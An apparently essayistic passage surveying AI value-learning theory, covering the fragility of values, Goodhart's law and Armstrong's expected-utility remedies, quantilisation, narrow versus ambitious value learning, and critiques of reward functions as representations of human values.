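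The first premise is widely accepted. Yudkowsky supports the second with thought experiments. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, would live in an illusion. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, but he doesn't claim that every omission would be.

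Armstrong agrees in part. In *On the fragility of values*, he imagines a utility function U equal to the smallest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. If a programmer forgets autonomy, an AI that maximises the rest has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U is zero too. But suppose the programmer includes all hundred components and adds an error W that always lies between 0 and 1, so that the AI maximises U + W. The AI gives up some U only if it gains at least as much W, so it can lose at most 1 unit of U. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them but reasonably robust once the definition is complete.

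This distinction matters because "slightly wrong values" can mean two things. The household robot from the earlier example divides its effort between cooking (a) and cleaning (b), and the true utility is ln a + ln b. If the robot's utility function includes both tasks but gives cleaning the wrong share w of the total weight, it maximises (1 − w) ln a + w ln b and so spends exactly the share w of its effort on cleaning.

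| Weight on cleaning | True utility with 10 units of effort | True utility with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 3.22 | 7.82 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 6.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0 | no lower limit | no lower limit |

With a weight of 0.1, the robot does nine times as much cooking as cleaning. The household is very different from the ideal, but the loss stays at 1.02 however powerful the robot becomes. Even with a weight of 0.01, a robot with 100 units of effort does better than a perfectly informed robot with 10. Armstrong would call this kind of outcome adequate. If the weight is zero, extra power doesn't help.

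The example depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of cooking or cleaning adds less than the one before. If the true utility were instead linear, such as 2a + 3b, and the robot believed it was 3a + 2b, the robot would only cook, although cleaning was worth more. It would lose only a third of the best possible utility, because a household without cleaning would still have value. So diminishing returns make wrong weights less harmful and missing values more harmful.

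The third premise, that strong optimisation removes whatever the goal omits, is not always true. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that modern economies produce large amounts of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. The reader also suggested that people value autonomy mainly because it helps them get other things, in which case an AI that valued those things might preserve autonomy without being told to. Another reader replied that many libertarians value autonomy for its own sake. The premise is most plausible when the omitted value competes for resources with the values in the goal, as in the formal result on omitted features.

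How far optimisation goes wrong also depends on how large the errors can get. Suppose an AI selects the future with the highest score, and each score is the future's real value plus an independent error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the result can still be good if large errors are rare enough. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it, so one extreme error is much less likely than a fairly large error combined with a fairly high value. If value and error have the same spread, about half of the amount by which a top score exceeds the average is real value. But if huge errors are more common than huge values, the selected future may have little more than average value. An AI that searches for high scores may also create situations in which the errors are no longer independent.

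On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent AI need not see endless repetition as pointless, because human boredom is a product of our evolution. He expects most possible maximisers to explore only as much as is useful and then keep repeating the best option they have found. That seems right for an agent with a fixed goal, but an agent that knows its goal may be incomplete has a reason to be careful.

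### Telling the agent that something is missing

Armstrong's replies to the fragility argument use this kind of knowledge. They concern Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises it. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an AI has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables. It knows five that people care about, but it doesn't know which 100 of the others they also care about. Investing x units in a variable raises it from 0 to √x, but some "stiff" variables need 40 times the investment to reach the same value.

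An AI that maximises the average of the five known variables raises each to about 14 and leaves the rest at zero. Armstrong then tries two other goals. With 40 stiff variables, the costs he states give these results:

| Goal | Five known variables | Ordinary unknown variables | Stiff variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of all that matter | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
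| Expected minimum of all that matter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The second goal reflects the fact that unknown variables matter, and the third also reflects that losing any one of them would be very bad. With the third goal, the AI protects everything, but the known variables fall from 14.1 to 0.62. Armstrong mentions softer versions of the minimum that allow more compromise.

The example shows that an agent can maximise expected utility without neglecting what it is unsure about. But its designers gave it a complete list of 1,005 variables and told it that more of each is never bad. Armstrong acknowledges both limits. A complete list would already solve much of Yudkowsky's problem.

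*When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) sets out when an agent with several candidate utility functions is reasonably safe. As with any uncertain reward, the agent should plan with the probability-weighted average of the candidates, give the ideal function a high enough probability, and put the candidates on comparable scales. If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the candidates must also reflect that. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between two goals, and gives the first a 51 per cent chance of being the right one and the second 49 per cent. If returns are constant, it spends all its time on the first. If each goal's value is the square root of the time spent on it, the agent spends 52 hours on the first and 48 on the second.

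Armstrong thinks the hardest part is ensuring that the ideal function has a high enough probability. A learner that prefers simple explanations will tend to favour simpler functions, which leave out some of what matters.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, argues that a mixture of wrong functions is another wrong function. Even if the mixture includes the true function, the agent may choose a plan that scores badly on it. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One plan scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the true one, while a compromise scores 0.85 on all ten. The agent chooses the first plan because its average is higher, at 0.9. In general, the chosen plan isn't guaranteed to score above 0 on a candidate with a probability below one half.

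Armstrong answered that this requires the true function to be roughly linear in resources. If returns diminish steeply, a compromise may give every candidate 0.95, and the agent will choose it. The reply's author accepted that such extra assumptions help, but preferred not to rely on one about resources. Candidates learned from the same evidence should agree about many things, which would make it harder to satisfy nine candidates while completely failing the tenth. Nobody in the exchange showed how much agreement to expect.

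An agent can learn something just from knowing that maximising its goal would be harmful. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of an AI running a factory that is supposed to make nails, where output is measured by counting straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory normally makes 10 pieces, all of them nails, but could make 1,000 pieces, none of them nails. If the AI knows only that the count may be wrong in either direction, the possible errors cancel and it makes 1,000 pieces. If it also knows that maximising the count is worse than carrying on as usual, it rules out every candidate goal under which the 1,000 pieces would be better. The greater the gain in the count, the larger the hidden loss must be, so this knowledge constrains a powerful agent more than a weak one.

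But the rule excludes only that one plan. A reader pointed out that the AI could find another plan with the same fault and nearly as high a count, such as making 999 pieces. Armstrong replied that one can't expect too much from a single bit of information.

None of these replies works well for a value that is on the list but wrongly defined. Yudkowsky describes a mind that enjoys imaginary friendships. That mind does give weight to "friendship", so raising the weight, or assuming diminishing returns, would only make it more careful to supply the illusion.

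### Limited tasks and every situation

How complete and correct the values have to be depends on what the AI can do. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a system that only chooses the next song needs to know very little about its user. A more powerful AI can influence more outcomes, including some that have never occurred, and needs to know accurately how people would value all of them. In the household robot example, more power didn't increase the loss from a wrong weight, but it let a robot with a missing value put more effort into the wrong things. A more powerful AI therefore needs a more complete set of correctly defined values, while the exact trade-offs between them may matter less.

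Designers can also limit how hard the AI optimises. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* recommends studying quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose one in a million of the actions a person might take would end in disaster. If the agent picks from the 1 per cent that its reward ranks highest, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous action is in that group. If it picks from the top 0.01 per cent, the risk could be one in 100. An agent should therefore be more selective only if its designers have good reason to trust the reward.

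Christiano distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning by the range of situations each must cover. A narrow learner works out that a person wants an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones. An ambitious learner tries to find out what she wants in the very long run, well enough to go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. It might spend years on projects that she would never have chosen. It would need answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single "what I want" to find.

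Shah adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging new situations. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), he describes narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to generalise. Most positive results on inferred rewards fit that description, because they assume known features, a familiar environment or limits on the reward.

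Christiano thinks the narrow approach could go further than it first appears, even for an AI that plans far better than people can. People have some clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and better understanding what they want. An AI could pursue these with its full ability without settling what people's ultimate values are. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors or carry out a long plan through a series of short-term tasks.

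This makes the problem smaller, but the AI still has to get some concepts right. If it understands "control" poorly, it may give its owner a working switch but leave them unable to tell when to use it. Christiano acknowledges that the approach requires robust versions of such concepts. The AI still has the advantage of being able to keep asking about them as circumstances change.

Armstrong is more ambitious, but he also wants to limit how far the AI departs from familiar conditions. He objects to a future in which our moral categories break down, because large losses seem more likely there than large gains, but he doesn't object to a hugely transformed future in general.

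### Are reward functions the wrong form?

Some critics think a reward function would misrepresent a person's values even if a learner had unlimited evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives several reasons, one of which is that a reward depends only on the present step, while people care about patterns over time. Suppose someone visits a friend on Sunday because she promised to. Her reward for the visit should depend on the promise, which is in the past. A designer can add "has an outstanding promise" to the description of the present state. But the description might have to include most of her history to cover gratitude, fairness and a coherent life story as well.

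A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem but makes inference harder, because it allows even more degenerate explanations, such as a utility of 1 for exactly what she did and 0 for everything else.

The other main objection applies to both kinds of function. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and yet not consider them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in the second country would make her prefer it, but it may not. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. The paper cites experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

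If there are gaps, regret isn't always defined, because there may be no best option to compare with. An agent could still avoid any option that is worse than another in every way the person cares about. The paper suggests representations that would allow this, such as a separate score for each value. It also proposes modelling decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by concepts such as helpfulness or beauty, weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

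The paper concludes that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For broader assistants, it recommends aiming instead for the standards that people would agree on for a good assistant. That would give engineers something more public to test against than one person's hidden utility function, but people would first have to agree on the standards.

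Reward functions can still serve as approximations despite the objection. The paper itself says they are useful because they are compact, and a long list of comparisons would be little help with new choices. A number for each minute of driving is probably enough for a navigation system, but if an AI advises people on whether to emigrate, a single number could hide the conflict they need to think about.

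### Inferring values from other values

People can never demonstrate most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He inferred this from things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health, rather than from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI should also infer values from other values as well as from actions.

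He gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. In his model, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that she cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination would lower her risk from 10 to 5 per cent. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is

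(0.05 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 5.

If she learns that she is immune, the value of being vaccinated falls to zero. A learner that had only assigned a reward of 5 to being vaccinated would not predict this drop, and would have no basis for inferring that she might want other protection from the flu.

De Font-Reaulx blames the usual representation of human values in inverse reinforcement learning for this kind of mistake. That seems slightly too strong, because the learner normally knows the transition probabilities and could assign the penalty to the flu itself. But Miriam's choice fits both rewards equally well, much as the driver's choices fit both her true reward and its rival. The learner could often find out which reward is Miriam's by asking her why she wants the vaccine.

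The method depends on knowing Miriam's beliefs and her more basic values, and an error in either will spread to everything inferred from them. It also doesn't settle what to do about false beliefs. For example, de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone get cigarettes if he values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless.

De Font-Reaulx expects the method to work even for unprecedented catastrophes, because they would destroy things that people are known to value. This supports Armstrong's hope that an AI could recognise the worst outcomes without an exact account of human values. Armstrong's worry about situations in which familiar concepts break down remains. An AI can use what people already think about illness to infer that they don't want a new disease. But if plants turned out to be conscious, people's existing values might not determine what they would want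 done about farming.
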